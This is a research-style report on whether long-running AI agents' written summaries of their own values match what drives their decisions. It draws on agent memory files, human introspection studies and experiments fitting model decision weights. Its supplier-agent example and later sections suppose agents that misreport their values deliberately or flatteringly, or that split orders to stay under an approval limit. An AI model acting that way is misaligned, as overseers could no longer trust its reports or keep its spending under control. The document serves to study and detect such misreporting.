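# The reliability of long-running AI agents' summaries of their own values

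## What a self-summary of values is and what oversight needs from it

A long-running agent is an AI model that uses tools and stored notes to keep working on a job across many sessions, sometimes for weeks or months. A self-summary is any text the agent writes about its own values, priorities or ways of deciding, such as a note on what it will refuse to do. The agent may write it for its own later use or for the people who oversee it.

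Overseers have reason to want these summaries because six months of work leaves more logs than anyone will read, and a page on the agent's values looks like a digest of those logs that a person can check in a minute. But a language model can write a fluent, plausible page about its values whether or not the page matches what drives its decisions. Most experiments testing whether such summaries are accurate date from 2025 and 2026, though psychologists have studied the same question in people for far longer.

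### How an agent carries notes from one session to the next

A language model produces its output from its context, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines as the set of tokens (words and word fragments) that go into the model when it generates. In an ordinary agent the model does not change between sessions, so last week's events can affect today's decision only if the context includes text about them. Context space is limited, and every file, web page and tool result takes up part of it. According to Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, agents on complex tasks often use it up.

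One remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a shorter summary. In the version described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model writes this summary itself, either when the developer asks or when the input reaches a set size. The developer can keep the latest turns word for word and supply different summarising instructions. Some loss is unavoidable because, as Menon (2026) points out in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, the model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter later.

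The other remedy is to keep notes on disk. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, uses plain text files, and according to its *Memory overview* the model remembers only what is saved in them. The agent writes daily notes, while longer-lived facts and decisions go in MEMORY.md, which the software loads when a session starts. Just before compaction, the software inserts a silent turn reminding the agent to save anything important. A background process called "dreaming" scores older notes and promotes some to MEMORY.md. If that file outgrows its budget, the software shortens the copy sent to the model but not the copy on disk, so a person who opens the file may read sentences that no longer reach the agent.

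Many such systems also have an identity file, a stored text on the agent's character and values that the software loads at the start of each session. In OpenClaw, this file is called SOUL.md, and users can edit it from a settings page. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the file's contents as persona, tone and boundaries. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the text goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any conversation, and has high priority over other instructions. The Hermes agent also uses a SOUL.md file, and Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* warns users that edits take effect only when the next session begins.

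In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents on a simulated island for thirty hours and wiped each agent's context every hour. Only the workspace files carried over, including a SOUL.md that described the agent as curious, a log of events and a file of knowledge. One agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed on the ground, but later tried it and found that it could. When the researchers deleted a false belief from an agent's memory, the agent performed better on a later task. A stored sentence can affect later work whether or not it is true, and this includes sentences about the agent itself.

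### Where self-summaries arise and who reads them

The clearest source of an agent's self-summary is its identity file, which the agent may edit. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* gives every new agent a set of values and boundaries, describes the file as "yours to evolve", and asks the agent to tell the user about any change.

Other self-summaries come out of reflection, a step in which the software prompts the agent to review its memories. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 25 agents compete for water. Each agent has a fixed profile of its initial values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, along with an editable copy. The agent scores its new memories for importance. When the total passes a threshold, the software shows the agent both profiles and a selection of those memories, and the agent decides whether to revise the copy. One agent added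 the line "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system with a memory category called "self" and a hidden internal agent that runs on a timer to reflect and tidy up.

The run that writes a sentence about an agent may also differ from the run that made the decisions. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview, a model chosen by the developer reads an agent's memory store and up to 100 past session transcripts, then writes a reorganised store with new "insights". Finally, if an overseer asks the agent what it values, the answer is also a self-summary, even if nobody saves it.

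The agent itself reads these summaries most regularly, in its next session. Users and developers read them when they review the agent's work, and in Synergy other agents read a public profile before they collaborate. Some products help human readers trace where a memory came from. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that records which agent and session produced each memory. Dreams creates a new memory store and leaves the original untouched, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. An overseer can use such records to learn who wrote a sentence and when, but needs other evidence to judge whether it is true.

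### An agent that chooses suppliers

Suppose an agent has chosen a manufacturer's parts suppliers for six months. For each order, it compares bids by price, delivery time, safety record and labour standards. Its identity file contains the sentence "I put safety first." A manager reads this while deciding whether the agent may place larger orders without review.

The manager has to identify what kind of statement the sentence is before asking whether it is true. An identity file mixes several kinds, and each requires different evidence.

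| Kind of statement | How it might read in the supplier agent's file | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Value assigned by a developer or user | "Put safety first when comparing bids." | Someone with authority gave this instruction; the file's history can settle it |
| Value the agent infers about itself | "I have learned that safety matters most to me." | Safety does carry the most weight in the agent's choices |
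| Record of conduct | "In March I turned down the cheapest bid over its accident record." | The rejection happened, and the accident record was the reason |
| Promise | "I will not buy from a firm with an open safety violation." | Later orders keep to it |

"I put safety first" could belong in any row. If a developer wrote it in week one, it shows what the company wanted but not how the agent later behaved. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) propose separate fields in the file for values and their order of precedence, commitments, the agent's lineage, and who may change what. They also distinguish recalling a value from enacting it, since an agent can recite its priorities in the right order and then choose an action that violates that order.

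The manager is deciding about future orders, so it is more useful to read the summary as a claim about how the agent chooses. A decision driver is a factor that changes the decision when it alone changes. Purchase records alone may not reveal the drivers. If the firms with the best safety records also deliver fastest, an agent that looks only at delivery time will seem, from its purchases, to prioritize safety. A direct test is to show the agent two bids, then show it the same bids with the safety records swapped. If the agent sticks with its original choice after the swap across many such pairs, safety is not driving its decisions.

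The word "first" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the safer firm always wins and other factors only break ties, or that the agent rejects any firm below some safety floor and then buys on price. It might also mean that safety has the largest attribute weight, a number for how strongly one feature of the options moves a choice. Suppose one firm has a marginally better accident record than another but charges twice the price. An agent of the first kind must buy from the safer firm. An agent that applies a floor will buy the cheaper part if both firms clear the floor, and an agent that only gives safety the largest weight may do so too. Weights also depend on scale. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, rescale each feature by its lowest and highest possible values, so that a weight expresses how much the step from worst to best counts. On such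 a scale, "safety has the largest weight" is a definite claim that an experiment can show to be false.

### Accurate reports and grounded ones

An agent's stated values are the priorities it reports, while its revealed values are those an observer infers from its choices. Ng and colleagues caution that a model's self-description, behaviour and underlying preferences may not match, so they treat a revised profile only as a change in text.

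Faithfulness is the degree to which a self-description matches the decision process it describes. Atkinson and colleagues measure it by estimating a model's decision weights from its choices, asking the model in a separate conversation to state its weights, and correlating the two sets. A high correlation does not show why the two agree. Grounding also requires that the process cause the description, so that the match does not come from luck or general knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is correct, but the model may give it because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

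Grounding can again be tested by changing the internal property and checking whether the report changes with it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the criterion this way, and *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) includes the same causal link in its definition of an introspective report. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler failure, taken from earlier work by Morris and Plunkett, in which a model forms a separate internal structure that happens to match the state it reports on. Its reports are accurate as long as the two continue to match.

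Suppose an agent writes in its summary that it weighs safety most heavily. This is true, but the agent wrote it only because AI assistants usually write such things. If a run of late deliveries then shifts the agent towards speed, nothing will prompt it to revise the summary, which will mislead its manager just when the manager needs a warning.

Lindsey adds a stricter condition: the causal path must stay inside the model and not run through text it has already produced. Oversight doesn't need this condition. An agent that infers from its own purchase log that safety was usually the deciding factor in its orders has learned something useful, as Lindsey grants for inferences of this kind in general. Its conclusion deserves the same trust as a competent analyst's conclusion from the same log.

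A self-description in an identity file also affects the behaviour it describes. Once "I put safety first" is in the system prompt, it works as an instruction, and the agent may favour safe suppliers because of it. The manager can check this by removing the sentence and repeating the exchanged-records test. But the file is seldom the only influence. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), restoring an agent's original self-description did not restore its original behaviour after the agent had built up memories under an edited version.

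### Honest error and deliberate misreporting

Suppose the tests show that price drove the orders and safety barely counted. The agent may have confabulated, meaning it gave a sincere but invented account. In that case, it would have answered the question about its values the way such agents usually do, without drawing on how it had been choosing. Lindsey notes that training data contain many demonstrations of introspection, so a model can imitate introspection without introspecting.

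Alternatively, the agent may have misreported on purpose. This requires no claim about conscious intent, only that information about the role of price was available to the agent when it wrote the sentence, that it uses this information elsewhere (in forecasting its next order, say), and that it wrote something different because of how the reader would react. A strategic account should change with the audience and the stakes, whereas a confabulated one should stay much the same. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried a related check, a survey technique in which the respondent states only how many items on a list apply, so that no single admission stands out. The technique did not help where direct questions had failed, which is some evidence against plain concealment in their setting. Training may also leave a model with a general tendency to give flattering answers,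 without any calculation about a particular reader, and this case falls somewhere between confabulation and strategic misreporting.

Better questions or further training might fix confabulation, but they may do little against an agent that misreports its values on purpose. The overseer of such an agent has to rely on evidence that the agent does not write.

### What the overseer needs

If the manager is to rely on "I put safety first" when giving the agent more freedom, the statement needs to meet six requirements. It should accurately describe the agent's choices, under a stated definition of "first". It should also be grounded, meaning that it changes when the agent's priorities change.

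A self-summary should also be self-specific, meaning that it describes this model and not just AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar test for this by asking a model about its own behaviour and then asking it the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If the general answer predicts the model's behaviour just as well, the self-report adds nothing, and this is what they found. For example, almost any assistant would mention safety if asked what a purchasing agent ought to value, so a manager learns very little about a particular purchasing agent when its summary mentions safety.

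A self-summary has to be current, but it describes the agent as it was on the day of writing. Since then, the agent may have gathered six months of memories, or the company may have moved the agent's files to a newer model. Outdated text can also remain in the files, since Cloos and colleagues' island agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

It is harder to ensure that a summary covers all of an agent's harmful tendencies, because it can be true and still leave out something important. An agent that truthfully says it puts safety first might also split large orders to stay under the approval limit, or ignore labour standards when a deadline is close. Agents can also leave things out without trying to hide them. Zhao and Zhao gave agents an identity that included a "parent", an earlier identity from which they descended. The agents named the parent in 48 of 48 cases when asked directly,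 but in only one of 48 open-ended self-portraits that were meant to cover where they came from. An omission from a free-form summary is therefore weak evidence that a tendency is absent, and an overseer who is worried about order-splitting should ask about it directly.

The last requirement is that the summary should not change when the agent has an incentive to look good. The supplier agent's file goes to the person who decides how much freedom the agent gets, and the agent's training probably favoured answers that people like to read. Blandfort and Pawar found that models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. The manager can check for a similar bias by requesting the summary twice, once as a routine note and once as the document that will settle the agent's spending limit, and comparing what the agent admits in each.

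## How well people know the reasons for their own choices

To check a person's stated reason for a choice, a researcher has to learn the real one in some other way. Psychologists have planted an influence to see whether people mention it, secretly swapped the thing a person chose, and calculated people's priorities from many of their choices. People often gave confident reasons that could not be right when the influence was hidden or the thing they chose was swapped. But they were often right about how much they cared about features laid out in front of them, and they knew more about this than outsiders who had seen the same choices.

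### Planted influences

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a test they ran in a shop under the guise of a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it could have played a part when the interviewer asked about it directly.

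The researchers found the effect by accident while trying and failing to influence people through smell. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists later experiments in which people favoured the middle item instead. An experimenter therefore has to measure an influence in the setting being studied before judging anyone's account of it.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. These explanations were not all wrong. If 10% of people name the target without any prompting, about half of those who named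 it after learning the pairs would have done so anyway. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that a planted influence may be only one of several causes, so a person who names another may be naming a real one.

In the halo experiment, which is harder to explain away, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold and rigid in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, yet most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking the teacher had affected their ratings of these traits. They said the traits had made them dislike him, which reverses cause and effect.

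Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for their reasons rely on a shared theory of what usually causes such a choice, and report whatever cause seems plausible, rather than looking back at the process that produced the choice. Quality, unlike position, is a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings. On this account, people can be right only when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

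### The comparison with outside observers

If the reasons people give for their choices come from shared theories about behavior, a stranger who hears only a description of the situation should explain a choice as well as the person who made it. To test this, an experimenter asks participants what influenced them, asks a separate group what would influence people in that situation, and compares both sets of answers with the measured influence. If the participants are no more accurate than the second group, their reports add nothing to common knowledge. Comparing an AI model's self-report with its description of "capable AI agents in general" follows the same logic.

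Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and students who had read the shortened version predicted almost exactly the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson also cite Latané and Darley's experiments, in which people were less likely to help in an emergency when others were present. Participants denied that the others had influenced them, and people who only heard the experiments described also predicted no influence.

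*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, that their participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenter expected, and that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded measure of access. If someone buys a coat because it is cheap, the buyer may know this directly while a stranger guesses it from general knowledge. Their answers will match, but the match doesn't show where the buyer's answer came from. Agreement is better evidence of a shared theory when both give the same wrong answer, as with the crib passage. By the late 1980s the debate had stalled. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes one reviewer, White, who thought the original claim untestable because nobody could say how "introspective access"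 relates to the accuracy of a report.

Nisbett and Wilson also say that they chose the situations they studied largely because they expected people to be wrong about their reasons. Experiments selected this way can show that a fluent, sincere reason may have nothing to do with the choice, but they cannot measure how often people are wrong in everyday life. The researchers were no better at predicting which influences would affect participants than the participants were at reporting them.

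### Swapping the choice

A newer method doesn't require researchers to identify a hidden influence on a person's choice. The experimenter lets the person choose between items, secretly replaces the chosen item with the rejected one, and asks for reasons. People who don't notice the swap, a failure called choice blindness, often give reasons for choosing the item they rejected.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. He had hidden a card showing the other face behind each picture. After the participant chose, he laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across, covering the visible one with his sleeve.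 The participant then picked up the card, which showed the face they had rejected, and explained the choice.

Participants objected immediately to 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only in interviews afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. Even when they had unlimited time and the faces did not look much alike, they objected immediately to no more than 27%.

Some of the participants' reasons were certainly invented, because they cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Others could only have come from the original choice. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said he had picked her because she smiled. Raters compared the explanations without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the two groups.

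In their 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues looked more closely for differences between ordinary and invented explanations, using 391 explanations from 80 new participants. They compared more than 30 features of the language and found no statistically significant difference after a standard correction for the number of comparisons. With similar methods, they could easily distinguish men's explanations from women's. The result suggests that people may construct ordinary explanations in the same way as invented ones, although different processes could also produce similar sentences. In either case, a reader cannot use the detail or confidence of an explanation to judge whether it is true.

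James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised two objections in a commentary printed with that paper. First, few people care deeply which of two strangers is more attractive, so inventing a reason may be easier than admitting that something has gone wrong. Second, participants may notice the swap but be reluctant to tell the experimenter. They suggested that swapping people's answers to moral questions would be a better test. They also distinguished knowing what one did from knowing why, and expected people to confabulate mostly about why.

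The Lund University group that devised the method replied that many participants were astonished to learn of the trick during debriefing. In the 2005 study, the interviewers had also asked people who reported no swap whether they would notice one, and 84% said they would. People who had seen the swap and kept quiet would be unlikely to answer that way. The group claimed only that its results suggest people may sometimes invent explanations for some of their decisions.

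The reply also mentioned an experiment with shoppers, later published in *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010). At a stand in a Swedish supermarket, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider inside, with one variety in each half. After each tasting the experimenter closed the jar and turned it over, so a shopper who went back for a second taste of the preferred jam got the other one. Shoppers objected at once to about 14% of swaps. The total rose to about a third when the researchers included swaps that shoppers mentioned at the end and cases where they only remarked that the sample now tasted or smelled different. Half the shoppers knew that they would take home the product they chose. This made no difference to detection for jam, but for tea these shoppers caught fewer swaps than the others (20% against 46%).

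The Lund group then ran the test that Moore and Haggard had asked for, surveying people on contested moral issues and secretly reversing some of their answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed between a third and half of the reversals at once, and defended the reversed positions in other cases. The objection was partly right, since people catch more swaps when the subject matters to them, but they still miss many.

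Wu applied the method to written text. Companies train language models partly on the judgments of paid annotators, who read two answers and pick the better one. Wu recruited 50 people online to do this task with 20 pairs each. For four of the pairs, the next page labeled the rejected answer as the participant's choice and asked for a justification. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One of them had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

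### What people notice without saying so

The 91% figure counts every swap that people did not object to, including any that they noticed but did not report. Wu used language models, with manual checks, to trace where the content of each justification came from. In 34.5% of swaps, the justification matched the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests some memory of the real choice. In another 35.5%, the justification was too vague to trace. It clearly drew on the swapped-in text in only 21% of swaps, so clear evidence of confabulation was much rarer than failure to object. Nine participants who had objected to none of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites a 2025 study of pupil size in which some people seemed to register a swap that they did not report.

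How the interviewer asks also matters. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face procedure, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided the participant through a description of the choice. Participants detected 80% of the swaps for those choices. This is strong evidence that choice blindness is not a fixed limit, but weaker evidence that people can find their reasons. The interview may only help people remember which face they picked, and they could remember that and still be wrong about why they picked it.

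### How an accepted swap changes later choices

People who accept a swap may later act on it. *Choice Blindness*, an overview of the Lund group's research, reports that when participants chose again later, they came to prefer the face they had first rejected. The group found a similar shift with monetary gambles. A week before the 2010 Swedish general election, it also changed people's voting intentions by reversing their answers to political questions. Wu concludes from these studies that a false record of a preference can help to create that preference.

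People may also fail to notice that their views have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who felt free to refuse tended to shift towards the position they had argued for. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students reported their new opinion as their old one, while a control group remembered accurately. Someone's sincere claim that they have always held a view is therefore poor evidence that they have. An agent that reads a false sentence about its values in its own notes might change in a similar way, but researchers have to test for that separately.

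### When people report their priorities accurately

The experiments described so far tested whether people can name a hidden influence or recognise what they chose. An overseer reading "I put safety first" wants to know how much each feature counts in a choice. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether people know this about their own choices, in five studies with final samples totalling 1,144 participants.

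In three of the studies, each participant chose 100 times between two rental homes or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Participants knew that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that the researchers would later ask them about it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had affected their choices.

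The researchers then estimated the weights from the choices alone. In the standard model, an option's value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by a weight:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ is the option's score on the first attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and w₁ is the weight of that attribute. Fitting the model finds the weights that best predict which option the person picked. Only 40% of participants fitted this model. The others used shortcuts, such as basing the decision on a single attribute, counting all the relevant attributes equally, or considering only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. Earlier studies assumed that everyone used the full model, so they probably underestimated what people knew.

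For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relation. The averages were 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Many participants in the home studies had relied on one attribute, which is easy to report. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the home studies, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

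People knew less about the rule they had used to combine the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. In the supplier example, an agent could be right that safety matters most to it but wrong about whether it applies a minimum safety standard.

Finally, Morris and colleagues ran a stricter version of the observer comparison, in which each observer saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for reporting the weights correctly. Even with this record as well as common knowledge, observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the people who had made the choices. This is direct evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's view that accurate reports come entirely from shared theories. The participants had some further source of information, though the observers reached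 much of the same accuracy without it.

That further source may not be introspection. A person might remember earlier house hunts, or hold a correct theory about themselves that a stranger lacks. Morris and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because experience with homes or films did not make reports more accurate, and observers who resembled their partner demographically did no better than others. As a more decisive experiment, they propose shifting people's weights with a subtle visual cue and seeing whether their reports shift too. This would test grounding, whereas the five studies test accuracy and the advantage over an outsider.

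Individuals' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including people's ratings of their own self-insight, predicted who would do well.

### How high a perfect report would score

A correlation of 0.5 might look mediocre, but fitted weights are estimates, so even perfect self-knowledge would not score 1. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, show how to find the realistic maximum. In their method, which they call Knowledge of Weights, participants choose 14 times among three options described by six attributes, then divide 100 points among the attributes according to how much each one counted. A statistical model estimates how much each person values every level of every attribute. The revealed weight of an attribute is its share of the total range:

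weight of attribute j = 100 × (highest value of j − lowest value of j) ÷ (sum of these differences over all attributes)

If going from the worst commute to the best adds 3 units of value, and the differences for all six attributes add up to 10, commuting has a weight of 30%. Because the weights must sum to 100%, a rise in one forces the others down, which can create false correlations. The researchers therefore convert both sets of weights to a logarithmic scale before comparing them.

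Researchers compared the weights people said they gave to different factors with the weights revealed by their choices of homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners. The correlation between the two averaged about 0.5 in each area. Simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights scored only 0.59 to 0.65, and those who chose at random scored about zero, so real participants were closer to perfect self-knowledge than 0.5 suggests. The gap was clearer in how often stated and revealed weights pointed to different options. This happened in 14% to 17% of real choices, compared with 6% to 7% for the simulated people who followed their stated weights.

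Cash and Oppenheimer also calculate the correlation differently from Morris and colleagues. For each attribute, they test whether the people who say they care more about it really do. A theory that everyone shares, such as "price matters more than garden size", cannot produce a high correlation this way, because everyone who relied on it would give the same answer. Such a theory can raise a correlation calculated across one person's attributes, which is why Morris and colleagues needed observers.

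In one study, participants made a second set of choices a day or two after the first. The weights they stated were much more stable between the two days (an average correlation of 0.76) than the weights inferred from their choices (0.47). The researchers attribute much of this difference to people applying their preferences inconsistently. A self-description can therefore stay the same while behaviour changes, but it can still help predict that behaviour. The weights people stated on the first day predicted 82% of their choices on the second, compared with 84% for the weights fitted to their first-day choices and a third for guessing.

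### Why the results differ

The two lines of research studied different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues presented labelled attributes in a table, all of which a sensible person might care about. In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, the influence was the position of the stockings, which was unlabelled and which few people would accept as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson's own theory predicts accurate reports in the first case and errors in the second, so their experiments and the newer ones conflict more over how people arrive at accurate reports than over when they do.

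Other features of the tasks also make accurate reports easier. Making a hundred similar choices gives a person more evidence than making one, and may encourage simple strategies that are easy to describe. Participants also did better when an interviewer helped them or when questions took them through the attributes one by one. Conversely, a swap is most likely to go unnoticed when the options are similarly appealing and the person has no reason to doubt the display. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate when attributes are less explicit than in the study's tables, and in social decisions, where they may prefer not to know or admit their biases.

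The supplier agent's work contains both kinds of influence. Comparing bids on their listed features is much like choosing a home from a table. But the agent also sees the bids in some order, with company names and sales language. If the agent were like a person, its manager could expect it to report fairly accurately how it weighs safety against price, but not to mention any advantage it gave the last bid.

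### What carries over to language models

Researchers can use the same test designs on models, and planted influences are easier to study in models than in people. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups because nobody can make the same choice afresh with the stockings in a different order. A model can if the researcher starts a new session each time, so researchers can test what influenced a single decision by a single agent. They can also compare the weights a model says it gives to different factors with weights fitted to its choices, as Atkinson and colleagues do, or replace a recorded choice with a different one and ask the model to defend it.

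The observer comparison is probably the most useful method to borrow. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about why people choose things, so it can draw on the shared theories that Nisbett and Wilson describe. The observer should be another model given the same choices and questions, and the self-report deserves extra trust only to the extent that it is more accurate than the observer's answers. The simulated perfect and random reporters are also worth copying, because without them nobody can tell whether a correlation of 0.5 is good.

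People miss most swapped faces, but that is no reason to expect the same of a model. Nor does people's ability to report how much weight they give different factors when choosing homes show that an agent can do the same for its own choices. Even an identical procedure can measure something different in a model than in a person. A person in the face experiment relies on memory once the card is gone, whereas a model may still have its earlier answer in its context and can catch the swap by comparing two pieces of text. If the swap also alters the stored record, the model may have no trace of the original choice, while a person in Wu's experiment always had at least a chance of remembering.

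Explanations based on human motives should be applied to models with the same caution. Participants may deny an influence to avoid looking foolish, or may be too polite to mention a swap. A model may give similar answers only because of its training. The human evidence also doesn't settle whether a model can truly introspect, but an overseer can run all of these tests without knowing the answer.

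## Whether models can report the weights behind their decisions

When people chose homes from a table, they could report fairly accurately how much each feature influenced their choices. Researchers have since given language models similar tests. Unlike psychologists, these researchers can also train a preference into their subject and then check whether the subject reports it. Models report such preferences moderately well, and better with practice, but it is harder to establish where their correct answers come from.

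### Fitting weights to choices

The test compares two sets of numbers. To get the first, a researcher shows the model many pairs of options, each in a new conversation, and records its picks. A logistic regression then finds the weights that make those picks most probable. For two bids, A and B, with four features, the formula is:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

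P(A) is the probability that the agent picks A. The term d₁ is A's lead over B on the first feature, and w₁ is that feature's weight. The constant b captures any habit of picking whichever bid comes labelled A. If s is 0, the agent is equally likely to pick either bid, and as s grows, P(A) approaches 1. Dollars and days need a common scale, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, divide each lead by the feature's full range:

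dᵢ = (A's score − B's score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Atkinson and colleagues fit the weights to the model's probabilities instead of its choices, because a choice made with 98% probability carries more information than one made with 52%. This lets them estimate five weights from only 16 decisions.

The second set comes from the model's own report, in a separate conversation, and the correlation between the two measures faithfulness.

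Here is how this might look for the supplier agent, with invented numbers. Each bid scores low, medium or high on each feature, and a lead of 1 means that one bid scores one step higher than the other. The constant b is 0.

| Feature | Fitted weight | Reported weight | A's lead over B | Push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Delivery | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 0.4 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.8 |
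| Labour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent reports that safety matters most, but in its choices it gives price four times the weight of safety. The correlation between the two columns of weights is about −0.34. In the order shown, A is one step better on price and two steps worse on safety, so s is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 and the agent picks A with probability 0.69. The reported weights would make s negative and favour B.

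Price drove this choice. If the two bids had the same price, s would fall to −0.8 and the probability of picking A to 0.31. If they had the same safety record, the probability would rise to 0.83.

A manager can't conclude much from a correlation based on four weights. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so one in four will exceed 0.5 by chance. Researchers avoid this problem by pooling hundreds of weights across many kinds of choice. A manager with one agent would learn more from orders where the two sets of weights predict different picks, like the one in the table.

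### Preferences instilled by training

A model's ordinary preferences are a weak test, because a model that favours large, quiet homes can guess that it does from common sense. To rule this out, Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. For each character they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each character, without ever mentioning the weights.

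The models learned the preferences. Weights fitted to their new choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the random targets. The researchers then asked each model, in fresh conversations, to consider a choice on a character's behalf and report only the weights. The average of ten such reports per character correlated 0.54 with the fitted weights for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers asked the original models the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains very little of the result. The trained models also could not have inferred the weights by reading their earlier choices, because the fresh conversations contained none.

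The training that changed the models' choices must also have made their reports accurate, but it could have done so in more than one way. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices might, as a side effect, have taught a model to describe Macbeth in matching terms. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) likewise note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of the decision as it happens. A manager could still use reports based on stored knowledge, as long as that knowledge changes whenever the agent's choices do.

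### What practice at reporting teaches

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights behind their decisions, using the correct weights for half the characters as example answers, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini, close to the best results Morris and colleagues got from people, who had no such training.

The gain also carried over to choices the researchers had not shaped. When choosing for 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their own ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

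This is the most encouraging result for an overseer, since nobody deliberately instilled most of an agent's priorities. But it lacks the control that made the first experiment convincing. A model's idea of what Valjean wants is largely common sense, so its report can match its choices by drawing on the same common sense. The training might have improved the reports simply by teaching the models to use the −100 to 100 scale properly. Giving an outside model the same training and questions would show how much of the gain depends on self-knowledge.

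Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show how training on correct reports can go wrong. They trained small models to report a single internal number, such as how strongly one artificial neuron responds to a particular word. The models reported it accurately on new text. When the researchers overwrote the number while the model was running, reports about early layers sometimes followed the change, but reports about most late layers were no better than chance. In those late-layer cases, the models had learned to predict the number from other information that usually went with it, which the researchers call causal bypass.

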